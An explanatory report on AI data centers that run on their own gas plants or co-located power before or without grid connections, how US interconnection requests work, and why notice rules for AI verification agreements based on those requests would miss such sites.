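# AI Data Centers That Generate Their Own Power, and the Notice Rules That Miss Them

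## What is a grid connection request, and why would a notice rule rely on it?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most get their electricity from the public grid. The largest need far more than a utility can supply without warning, so the builder first files a formal application, called an interconnection request, with the utility or grid operator. The request often comes years before the computers start, so it is a natural point at which to require notice to a government or, under some future treaty, to other states. But some builders now install their own gas turbines or engines, or take power directly from a neighbouring plant, and start computing before the grid connection is ready or without one.

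Grid engineers call any consumer of electricity a load. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes large loads as customers "that significantly impact grid reliability and planning", such as data centers and industrial plants. Grid operators usually prefer a numerical threshold, often 50 or 75 megawatts (MW). Oracle reported the delivery of six of the eight buildings on its campus in Abilene, Texas, in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI puts those six at 618 MW, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*.

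### From application to power

The steps for requesting a grid connection are broadly similar across the United States, though names and fees differ. Texas is a good example because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes its forms and deadlines online.

The builder applies to the utility that owns the local lines, and the utility passes the application to ERCOT. For the current round, builders had until July 10, 2026 to get most forms to the utility, and utilities had until July 24 to send the package to ERCOT, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires the builder, among other things, to prove a legal interest in the site. The builder must also disclose other requests in Texas that might lead it to change or drop this one, and any backup generation that could cover at least half of its demand, as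 Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains.

A request also costs money. The law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000. According to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, a draft rule to implement the law would add a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per MW, or $5 million for a 100 MW site, on top of financial security and up-front payment of the direct connection costs. In Illinois, the utility Commonwealth Edison has proposed a $1 million deposit for initial engineering on loads up to 200 MW, plus $500,000 for each further 100 MW, according to comments the power company NRG (2025) submitted to the Texas regulator.

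Engineers then study how the new load would affect the network and which lines or substations it would require. ERCOT used to study each project separately. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved grouping qualified projects of 75 MW or more into a single study and dividing the available grid capacity among them. The first group is called Batch Zero.

If the study calls for upgrades, the builder signs agreements that set its share of the cost. These terms are changing. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators outside Texas to defend or change their rules for large loads. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals that all six have filed. The Southwest Power Pool, for instance, would cap the share of upgrade costs that the whole region pays and charge the rest to the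 new customer for up to 40 years.

The last step is energization, when the site may start drawing power. In Texas, ERCOT must first approve a separate energization request for a new standalone large load.

### Who holds the records

The utility holds the application, the grid operator holds what the utility forwards, and the public mostly sees totals. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker built on ERCOT's aggregate reports, lists about 410,000 MW of requests for March 2026. Of that, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energize and observed 3,883 MW in operation. Builders' disclosures about parallel requests have confidentiality protections, according to Jackson Walker's *Senate Bill 6 & Upcoming Changes to Texas Electric Regulations*.

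PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, has created a Large Load Registry. From October 12, 2026, utilities must report customers that use large amounts of power at a single site (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). FERC let the registry stand but rejected most of PJM's wider plan, partly because the plan intruded on the powers of the states (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The registry gives PJM more information about its large customers, but it is not a public list.

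Even officials with access to the queue can lack basic information about the projects in it. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. The audit asks for ownership, financial, water and community-impact information, and projects that withhold it could be denied grid access (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The request for ownership information suggests that the applications had not made clear who owns the projects. Local officials can know even less. In Hood County, Texas, a developer sought commissioners' support for a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without telling them who was behind it (McEntush, 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*).

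### How long it takes now

Getting a grid connection takes years in the busy markets. Under the Texas timetable of June 2026, ERCOT would publish the transmission plan for Batch Zero in fall 2027, more than a year after the application deadline, and any new lines would then have to be built. A builder who missed the deadline has to wait for the next batch, which ERCOT expected to open in summer 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. Most applicants told ERCOT that they expect to be running by 2030. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reported that the audit has already delayed Batch Zero, so all these dates may slip.

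In November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a 12-month process for studying large loads and new power plants together. PJM says this would be twice as fast as the current process, which implies that studies now take about two years. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, the first application window would be in late November 2027, so the first results would come around the end of 2028 even if FERC approves the plan.

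*The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), from the energy research group RMI, also describes "years-long waits" in major markets and links to an August 2024 Bloomberg story about a seven-year wait in Virginia. It says these waits lead developers to look for electricity elsewhere. So the delay that would give a notice rule its lead time also gives builders a reason to avoid the queue.

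### Why anyone would want advance notice

Grid operators want it for planning. They cannot build lines and secure generation for a customer they have not heard of.

The reason specific to AI comes from the literature on arms-control-style agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Inspectors would have to check that declared computing is what its owner claims and that nobody is running undeclared computing, whether in a known data center or a hidden one.

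Hidden sites are hard to rule out after construction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large facilities, so a determined government could do better. Notice before construction would make some of that searching unnecessary and give inspectors time to prepare. Several of the checks that Baker and colleagues describe rely on equipment next to the chips, such as power sensors and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They think owners could retrofit some of this equipment, but installing it during construction should be easier.

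Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor both chips and data centers, but would rely mainly on tracking chips, which come from a supply chain with few producers, rather than on detecting secret data centers. They argue that covert sites may be difficult to find and that advances in distributed training will let many separate data centers act as one. On their view, a notice rule for data centers would supplement chip tracking but could not replace it.

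No international agreement on AI data centers is in force, so no AI treaty contains a trigger based on grid connection requests. The leading proposals do not appear to include one either. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight of them into categories. Five of the eight include power consumption monitoring, which means searching utility records for the high, flat, round-the-clock demand typical of computing. That method works on sites that are already running. None of the categories is a duty to give notice when a builder asks for a grid connection, though the categories are broad, and a proposal could contain a version of this duty that they don't show. Such a trigger is therefore best treated as a design option that follows from existing grid rules.

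Basing a notice rule on the grid connection request has several advantages. The request comes early, possibly before the builder owns the land, since NRG has urged Texas to accept options and contracts as proof of site control. It states a figure in megawatts, which the builder has some reason to get right, because too low a number means too small a connection and too high a number can mean larger fees. The request goes to a utility with its own engineers, so a government would not have to rely on the builder's word alone. The need for a connection also provides leverage. As of June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas survey on their resource use, according to McEntush. By November 5, with grid access at stake, 93% of companies had answered ERCOT's information requests for the audit, according to Kern. The two questionnaires were different, but the contrast suggests that companies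 answer when their connection depends on it.

The request also costs money, which should discourage people from filing for projects they do not intend to build. Texas lawmakers had this aim, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* describes the fee and disclosures as a way to help ERCOT determine which load is likely to become "real". So far the screening looks weak. The Texas queue grew from 63 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) at the end of 2024 to 474 GW by mid-2026, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centers make up about 90% of the queue. McEntush writes that developers routinely file for several sites and that many projects have no customer yet. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A $100,000 fee is tiny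 compared with the billions a data center costs. The draft fee of $50,000 per MW would be a stronger deterrent, since it would total almost $24 billion across the whole queue.

A treaty body notified of every Texas request would therefore hear about a great many data centers that nobody will build. That nuisance is probably tolerable if the notices also cover the data centers that do get built.

### From megawatts to chips

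A connection request gives a size in megawatts (MW), while an AI agreement would more likely set its limits in computing power. The usual unit for converting between the two is the H100-equivalent, an amount of computing hardware equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. One H100 needs roughly 1 to 1.3 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server's power. Koopmanschap and Barten use the round figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents.

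The site as a whole needs more than the chips do, because of cooling and electrical losses. Engineers express this as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the facility's total energy to the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Typical values run from 1.2 to 1.5, according to the COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from the University of Texas at Austin. The conversion is then:

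site power = number of H100-equivalents × power per chip × PUE

For 100,000 H100s at 1 kW each and a PUE of 1.3, this gives 130 MW, a convenient but rough rule of thumb. At 1.3 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.5, the same 100,000 chips would need 195 MW. A request for 75 MW corresponds to between 50,000 and 62,500 H100s at 1 kW each, depending on the PUE. The estimate also depends on whether a quoted figure covers the whole site or only its IT capacity, the power available to the computing equipment, and announcements do not always make that clear.

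Newer chips change the ratio because they do more computing per watt. An H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of computing, so if a later chip does twice as much with the same power, 10 MW supports 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a given quantity of computing will fit into smaller facilities over time, and that better algorithms reduce the computing a dangerous system requires. A notice threshold in megawatts would have to come down every few years to keep covering the same capability.

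Megawatts also don't indicate what a site is for. Cryptocurrency mines run at full power day and night too, and US government statisticians have identified 137 of them in the country, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The figure in a connection request gives a rough upper limit on how much AI computing the grid supply could support, but further evidence is needed to establish whether the site does any.

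### Four ways of getting power

That ceiling holds only if the grid is the site's sole source of power. Four terms describe the alternatives, and they overlap.

Behind-the-meter generation is a power plant on the customer's side of the utility meter. The site may also have a grid connection, which it may use as its main supply or only as backup.

Bridge power is on-site generation that a data center uses until it is connected to the grid. The builder may file an interconnection request long before the data center starts using bridge power, or afterward.

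Co-location means placing the data center next to a power plant and connecting it on the plant's side of the grid connection, so that it takes electricity before that electricity reaches the public network. (The data center industry also uses "colocation" for a building where businesses rent space for their own servers, which is unrelated.)

An off-grid or islanded site has no connection to the public grid. ERCOT has said that such facilities "would generally fall outside" its interconnection process, though they may still have to register with the Texas utility commission.

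## How can an AI data center run before or without a grid connection?

A data center can run without the grid if someone builds it a private power plant, which nearly always burns natural gas.

### Why builders accept dearer power

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, largely because the site needs its own spare generators. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the typical cost of a power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT capacity at about $5 billion. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power plants, compares whole projects in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. It puts a typical data center building, without its chips, at $9 billion to $11 billion per GW. The head of Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene campus, gave a figure of $19.2 billion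 per GW for its own data centers, including the gas plants. A $5 billion power plant explains only part of that difference.

Builders pay the extra because an idle data center earns nothing. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimated that a company renting out AI computing takes in $10 million to $12 million per MW each year. At that rate, opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and revenue from a 1 GW site would match the cost of a $5 billion power plant in about five to six months. For companies that sell access to their own AI models, Holbrook and colleagues use a figure of $100 billion per GW a year, at which revenue would match the plant's cost in about 20 days.

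Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market. The higher one depends on demand staying as strong as it was in September 2026, but even the lower estimate is enough to justify a private plant if the alternative is waiting several years for a grid connection.

### The machines

Utilities get their best fuel efficiency from very large gas turbines, often above 250 MW each, paired with a steam turbine that runs on the exhaust heat. These "combined-cycle" plants turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but they take about two years to assemble once the parts arrive. Data center builders in a hurry therefore buy smaller machines and add them a few at a time.

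The quickest option is a turbine on a trailer. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, makes a 16 MW model that an ordinary truck can pull, and a builder who rents one can have it running within weeks. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground and attached to a generator. Piston engines work like the one in a car, though an 11 MW engine can be more than 45 feet long. Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and Bloom Energy has received nearly all the data center orders for them.

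Pandey and colleagues gave these figures in December 2025:

| Machine | Size of one unit | Delivery and installation | Cost per kW | Cold start to full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbine, including trailer-mounted models | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months new, much less if rented | $1,500–1,800 | About 20 minutes |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, then 2–4 weeks to install | $1,700–2,000 | 5–10 minutes |
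| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months; large ones can take 10 months to install | $1,700–2,000 | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | Weeks to install after delivery | $3,000–4,000 | Probably too slow for emergency backup |

Turbines have since become harder to get. Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that manufacturers had no open slots until after 2030, because data center builders were competing with utilities for the same machines. Orders have been moving to piston engines, which utilities want less. Smaller engines are also available, such as the 0.5 MW generator sets that Enchanted Rock (ERock) sells.

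This convenience comes with higher fuel use. Pandey and colleagues say a combined-cycle plant is 50% to 80% more efficient than a gas turbine on its own, which implies an efficiency of about 33% to 40% for the lone turbine. Their fuel-use figure for Bloom's cells works out to about 49% to 57%. Piston engines are more efficient than turbines at 50% to 80% of full output. This helps at a site that runs every engine below its limit so the others can cover if one fails.

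### Rapid swings in demand

Swings in power demand are a bigger problem for an off-grid AI plant than for an ordinary factory's generators. During AI training, many thousands of chips work in step, so their power use jumps while they calculate and drops while they exchange data, within milliseconds, as SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* explains. A Google chart reproduced there shows swings of about 15 MW at an AI data center, compared with 1.5 MW at a conventional cloud data center.

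On the public grid, the combined weight of many spinning generators absorbs such swings, but a private plant has to absorb them alone. At xAI's first Memphis site, swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second put damaging stress on the turbine shafts, and the company added 150 MW of Tesla batteries. Batteries can respond about as fast as the load changes, but they don't generate power and typically hold only two to four hours of energy. They therefore smooth the supply and cover short failures, while the gas machines supply most of the power. An executive at Liberty Energy, which builds such plants, said in July 2026 that battery power averaged half of gas capacity across its data center clients.

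Some sites use flywheels, heavy spinning wheels that can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds. Others use synchronous condensers, generator-like machines that spin without burning fuel and steady the voltage. According to Pandey and colleagues, Bloom claimed that its fuel cells needed no extra equipment to handle load swings. Holbrook and colleagues later described supercapacitors (devices that quickly store and release small amounts of energy) as part of the design, and estimated about 2 MW of them for every 3 MW of fuel cells.

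Large swings in demand can also raise pollution, because the low-emission burners in modern turbines work properly only above roughly half of full output. If demand falls below that level, emissions jump, and the operator may have trouble staying within its air permit.

### Bridge power

Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia on its own turbines since September 2025. The local utility had told the company that a grid connection would take many years. Vantage trucked in eight 16 MW turbines made by Solar Turbines, 128 MW in total, and they supply all of the site's electricity day and night, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Some neighbours live a few hundred feet away.

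Before the grid connection arrives, the generators feed the data center's own electrical equipment, and no power crosses a utility meter. Once it arrives, the utility's lines take over and the generators can become the backup, which saves the cost of a separate set of diesel generators. Pandey and colleagues add that training runs can tolerate more outages than most other computing, so a bridge plant for a training site may not need many spare turbines.

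The data center company doesn't have to own the turbines. xAI rented many of its turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. According to BIC Magazine's *Vantage Data Centers and Liberty Energy announce strategic partnership*, Liberty agreed to own and operate up to 1 GW of power plants for Vantage and sell the power to the companies that use Vantage's buildings. The plants' design leaves room for a grid connection later.

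In Virginia, Vantage had evidently approached the utility about a grid connection before the turbines arrived, though it's unclear whether it had filed a formal interconnection request by then. Liberty is also helping to develop a 2 GW campus in West Texas. It told investors that about the first 300 MW would start behind the meter in late 2027, that the site would probably be in ERCOT's Batch Zero, and that a grid connection could follow in 2028. If the site is in Batch Zero, the grid request came more than a year before the computers are due to start.

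Another Texas project may have to run for at least a year without a grid connection. The power company Vistra and two partners plan a 486 MW plant near Midland for an unnamed AI company. The plant would enter service in the last quarter of 2027, and a grid connection of up to 800 MW could follow as early as 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026). ERock will supply generators for the campus, according to Proctor's *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (2026).

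### On-site power with a grid connection

Some sites permanently keep both their own generators and a grid connection, which engineers call a grid-parallel arrangement. The size of the grid connection can vary widely. Holbrook and colleagues describe two versions of a 1,000 MW data center. One has 250 MW of generators and can import the full 1,000 MW from the grid. The other has 1,200 MW of generators and can import only 250 MW, so if it lost all its generators, it would have to find other power or cut its demand by 750 MW.

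Under rules that FERC ordered for PJM in December 2025, a data center next to its own generation can pay for only the transmission it reserves. In Mondaq's example, a 500 MW data center with 450 MW of generation could save tens of millions of dollars a year by paying transmission charges on 50 MW instead of 500 MW. The builder still files an interconnection request, but the figure in it may reflect the small connection rather than the size of the data center.

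The Abilene campus combines on-site generation with a substantial grid connection. Crusoe built a gas plant there to supplement limited utility power while it waits for more. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the first 1.2 GW of the campus runs on a mixture of grid and on-site electricity, and puts the plant at 300 MW. Other accounts give 350 MW or 360 MW. The difference may come from rounding or from counting maximum instead of usable output. At any of these sizes, the plant could cover only 25% to 30% of the 1.2 GW.

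Accounts of the plant's role differ too. Oracle has called it a backup and said the data centers draw mainly on the grid, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center". Pandey and colleagues describe Abilene as bridge power. Each account may be right for a different period, since a plant that carries part of the load today can become a backup when more grid capacity arrives.

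Texas approved the 360 MW plant in Abilene six days after Crusoe filed for an air permit. Construction of the first two buildings began in September 2024, and they were running about 12 months later. Later buildings fell behind schedule, and problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites.

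Ownership of the plant is harder to trace. Meszaros (2025), in *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*, told the Texas environmental regulator that the draft operating permit for a site in Abilene's county had passed to the "Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association". The site is probably the same campus, but neither name would help someone searching for OpenAI or Oracle.

Crusoe is also building two data centers for Microsoft next door. They will have their own 900 MW plant, more than twice the size of the first one.

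### Co-location at an existing plant

The Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania can produce 2,520 MW. In March 2024 its owner, Talen Energy, announced the sale of a data center campus beside the station to Amazon Web Services for about $650 million. The station's agreement with PJM already allowed it to supply 300 MW directly to a neighbouring data center. An amended agreement, filed in June 2024, would have raised that to 480 MW and correspondingly reduced the capacity the station could offer the grid.

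FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, on the grounds that PJM had not shown why this case needed terms that differ from its standard agreement. Opponents argued that other customers could pay as much as $140 million a year in costs that the data center would avoid. PJM's independent market monitor called it an "illusion" that a data center beside a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid.

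The monitor objects because the plant supplying a co-located data center remains connected to the grid, even though the data center's electricity bypasses the public network. If the data center connects to the same electrical system, the grid helps keep its supply steady, even if the site only ever exports power. Holbrook and colleagues therefore distinguish this "export-only" arrangement from a true off-grid site.

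FERC's decision did not ban co-location, and in June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a restructured deal for 1.9 GW. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules unreasonable because they did not make clear how a power plant could serve a neighbouring data center. It ordered PJM to offer four kinds of transmission service for data centers served this way. It also required owners of existing plants to go through PJM's full study process and pay for any grid upgrades if they want to add a co-located data center.

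A data center supplied by an existing power station doesn't have to wait for turbines, so its timetable depends on its own construction and the regulators. At Susquehanna, the change went through the power station's own interconnection agreement, which means a data center might never file a separate request.

Texas also requires notice to ERCOT and a review by the state's utility commission for some of these deals at plants that were already supplying the grid on September 1, 2025. In May 2026 the commission approved a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. When ERCOT orders it, the data center must cut its demand or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

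### Fully off-grid

Vantage is building a campus called Frontier for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, about 20 km from the Abilene campus. Frontier will have ten data centers with 1.4 GW of IT capacity. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, the campus will get all of its electricity from on-site gas engines, and its developers have announced no plan to connect to the grid. The plant includes 20 diesel engines for restarting the gas engines after a complete shutdown without outside electricity, known as a "black start".

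VoltaGrid, a company that sells power as a service, will build and operate the plant. TCEQ, the Texas environmental regulator, lists VoltaGrid as the applicant for the air permit and describes the project as an electric generating facility for "a nearby data center."

An off-grid site needs no interconnection request, but it may still become a grid customer later. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers* quotes an executive at the developer Skybox who said the company's newer projects would rely mainly on their own power "with a hope to eventually interconnect to the grid". A request would then come years after the site started running.

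The campus does not appear to have started computing. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that operations would begin "imminently". In November Texas approved a larger version of the power plant, and Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* described construction as "well underway" but did not report that any building was in use. Vantage Data Centers' *Shackelford County (Frontier)* schedules the first building for the second half of 2026. According to its project page, Cleanview expects first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027.

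Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate of August 2027. Epoch takes the completion dates that builders file with the state and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. One such filing with the state's licensing department, TDLR's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), lists February 15, 2027 for one of the data centers. Epoch's estimate could be too late if the builder installs equipment during construction, but the September claim was too optimistic unless the start went unreported.

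Off-grid sites must also provide their own reliability. The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time on average, which leaves roughly six hours of outages a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability, which allows about 88 or nine hours of outages a year, respectively. These projects expect to improve on that if they ever get a grid connection.

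### From engines to computing capacity

Someone who knows how many generators a site has might try to work out how much computing it can run. Shackelford shows how far off the answer can be. Holbrook and colleagues report more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each:

500 × 4.25 MW = 2,125 MW of generation

2,125 MW ÷ 1,400 MW of IT capacity ≈ 1.5

So the site has at least 1.5 MW of engines for every megawatt of computing equipment. Most of the extra goes to cooling. Pandey and colleagues say that large sites in Texas allow for a peak demand of 1.4 to 1.5 times their IT capacity, because the cooling must handle the hottest days. For Shackelford, that is 1,960 to 2,100 MW.

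The rest is spare capacity, which keeps the site running when an engine fails or needs maintenance. A fleet of 500 engines that each need minor servicing every 2,000 hours would require about 40 services a week. VoltaGrid's first permit covered 210 engines, including 13 backups, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*.

The surplus of generating capacity depends on the figure used. VoltaGrid's original order was for 2.3 GW, or 1.64 times the planned IT capacity of 1,400 MW. The November 2026 permit allows 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW, or 1.84 times. Treating all of the permitted megawatts as computing equipment would overstate the site's IT capacity by 84%, and dividing them by 1.5 would still give too high a figure, 1,720 MW. VoltaGrid may also install fewer engines than the permit allows.

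The ratio of installed capacity to demand varies because the number of spares depends on the machines. Pandey and colleagues describe supplying a site that needs 200 MW, including cooling, with either 26 engines of 11 MW each (286 MW in total) or nine turbines of 30 MW each (270 MW). The pipeline company Williams is building a plant for Meta in Ohio with 306 MW of turbines and engines to deliver the same 200 MW. Counting the megawatts of any batteries as generation would inflate the total further.

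When a campus also draws power from the grid, an estimate of its computing based on its generators alone will be too low. At Abilene, 360 MW of generators serve a 1.2 GW campus, so such an estimate would miss most of the computing.

The choice of chips adds more uncertainty to estimates of computing capacity than spare engines do. At 1 kW each, 1,400 MW of IT capacity would run 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch expects the finished Shackelford campus to have 3.6 million H100-equivalents, because Oracle will probably install newer Nvidia chips that do more computing per watt. Generator counts can therefore help identify a very large site, but estimating its computing capacity also requires knowing its spare generating capacity, cooling, any grid supply and which generation of chips it uses.

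### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement and example | Wiring | Who owns the generators | Time to start | Interconnection request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge power: Vantage, Virginia | On-site generators supply everything until the grid takes over | The data center company, a rental firm or a power company | Weeks after rented turbines arrive; usually one to three years for new machines | Needed eventually; the builder may file before or after the site starts |
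| On-site power with a grid connection: Abilene (mostly grid) | Generators and grid can both supply the site | The developer or a power company | About 12 months for the first buildings at Abilene | The builder files one, but it may cover only part of the site's demand |
| Co-location: Talen and Amazon, Susquehanna | The data center connects on the power plant's side of the grid connection | The existing plant's owner | No wait for generators; construction and regulatory review set the pace | The plant's owner may amend its own agreement instead |
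| Off-grid: Shackelford County | No connection to the public grid | A power company, VoltaGrid, builds and operates the plant | Still under construction in November 2026, 14 months after land clearing began | None, unless the site later joins the grid |

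## How much AI computing capacity is being built with its own power?

By late November 2026, US data centers were running 4.9 GW of their own gas plants, with another 15.8 GW under construction. Cleanview supplied both figures to MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Announced plans are many times larger, but published totals range from 56 GW to 189 GW because organisations count different things.

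### The main counts

In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 US data centers that planned to generate their own power. Their combined 56 GW was about 30% of all planned US data center capacity. Cleanview worked from permits and equipment orders, and found a specific equipment deal at about two-thirds of the projects. A June update of the same name, by Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, raised the count to 59 data centers and about 89 GW. For the update, Cleanview also used satellite images to check which power plants were under construction.

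By August the figure was 97 GW, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) introduced a daily tracker of more than 100 gas plants. The tracker is probably the source of MIT Technology Review's October total of more than 100 plants and over 115 GW. Capacity grew by about 30% from June to October. The counts of 59 and more than 100 aren't comparable, because the June report counted data centers and the tracker counts gas plants, and one campus can have several.

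BloombergNEF, an energy research firm owned by Bloomberg, tracks on-site gas plants at data centers using permits, news reports and company announcements. In March it counted 2 GW operating worldwide and 114 GW planned across 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Its US total was 126 GW in August, according to Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026). By November it was 165 GW, out of 181 GW worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

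The highest US figure, from the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor, is 189 GW of gas plants in development for data centers as of mid-2026 (Martos 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). In May, DiChristopher and Staines (2026) reported a similar total from S&P Global's energy researchers, 186 GW across 130 North American projects, but the two totals measure different things.

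| Source and date (2026) | What it counts | Total listed | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February | US data centers with their own generation | 56 GW | – | – |
| Thomas, June | US data centers with their own generation | 89 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Newsroom America, November | Gas plants at US data centers | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Bloomberg, March | On-site gas plants worldwide | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
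| EconoTimes, November | Gas plants alongside data centers, worldwide | 181 GW (165 GW in the US) | – | – |
| Martos, August | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | – |
| DiChristopher and Staines, May | North American data centers that plan on-site generation | 186 GW | – | – |

A dash means the published summary doesn't give the figure. Cleanview, BloombergNEF and S&P Global all sell data on this market, so they gain from interest in the trend. In its November research, which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, BloombergNEF argues for faster grid connections as a way to limit emissions.

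### Why the totals differ

S&P Global's 186 GW is the capacity of the data centers, some of which may take part of their power from the grid. The other trackers mostly add up the capacity of generators, often including spares. They can also disagree about a single plant. Thomas lists Meta's two plants in New Albany, Ohio, at 200 MW each, but *Behind-the-Meter Power Generation Increasingly Prevalent at U.S. Data Centers* (Funderburk, 2026) lists what appear to be the same two at 286.5 MW each.

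Global Energy Monitor counts any power plant whose main customer is a data center, whether the plant is behind the meter or "dedicated". A dedicated plant could deliver its power over the public grid, so this wider definition probably explains part of the gap between Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW and Cleanview's 89 GW at about the same date.

Later phases also inflate the totals. Amazon's GW Ranch site in Pecos County, Texas, has a permit for 7.65 GW of gas turbines. Funderburk, writing before Amazon's role became public, reported that the first phase is 1.3 GW and due in 2028. A tracker that counts the whole permit lists almost six times the capacity of the first phase.

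The headline totals also combine temporary plants, known as bridge power, with permanent ones. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that builders intend many of the plants to be temporary but may keep running them after a grid connection arrives. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso will run off-grid for its first five years and may then connect to the local grid. *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Amazon told Cleanview GW Ranch would move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow".

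BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections eventually. In July 2026 it knew of only one completed facility that was fully off-grid, xAI's Colossus 2 near Memphis, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*.

### Plans and construction

In Thomas's June report, about 60% of the 89 GW existed only as announcements or early plans, and another 36% had permits. Plants under construction made up 1.2% and operating plants 2.2%.

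Other trackers reported much more capacity under construction. BloombergNEF counted 7.5 GW in March, and Global Energy Monitor counted 16.9 GW in August. The total depends on what counts as under construction. Cleanview's 1.1 GW included only power plants that were being built. The figure rose to about 7.8 GW when Thomas counted every project where work on the data center was visibly under way. In Shackelford County, for instance, five buildings were going up, but satellite images did not yet show any generators.

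Many of the remaining plans lack basic details. More than half of Global Energy Monitor's data center projects have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter have no start year. BloombergNEF could find a target date for only 56% of the 124 GW it was tracking in July, and its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) calls 50 GW of the total speculative.

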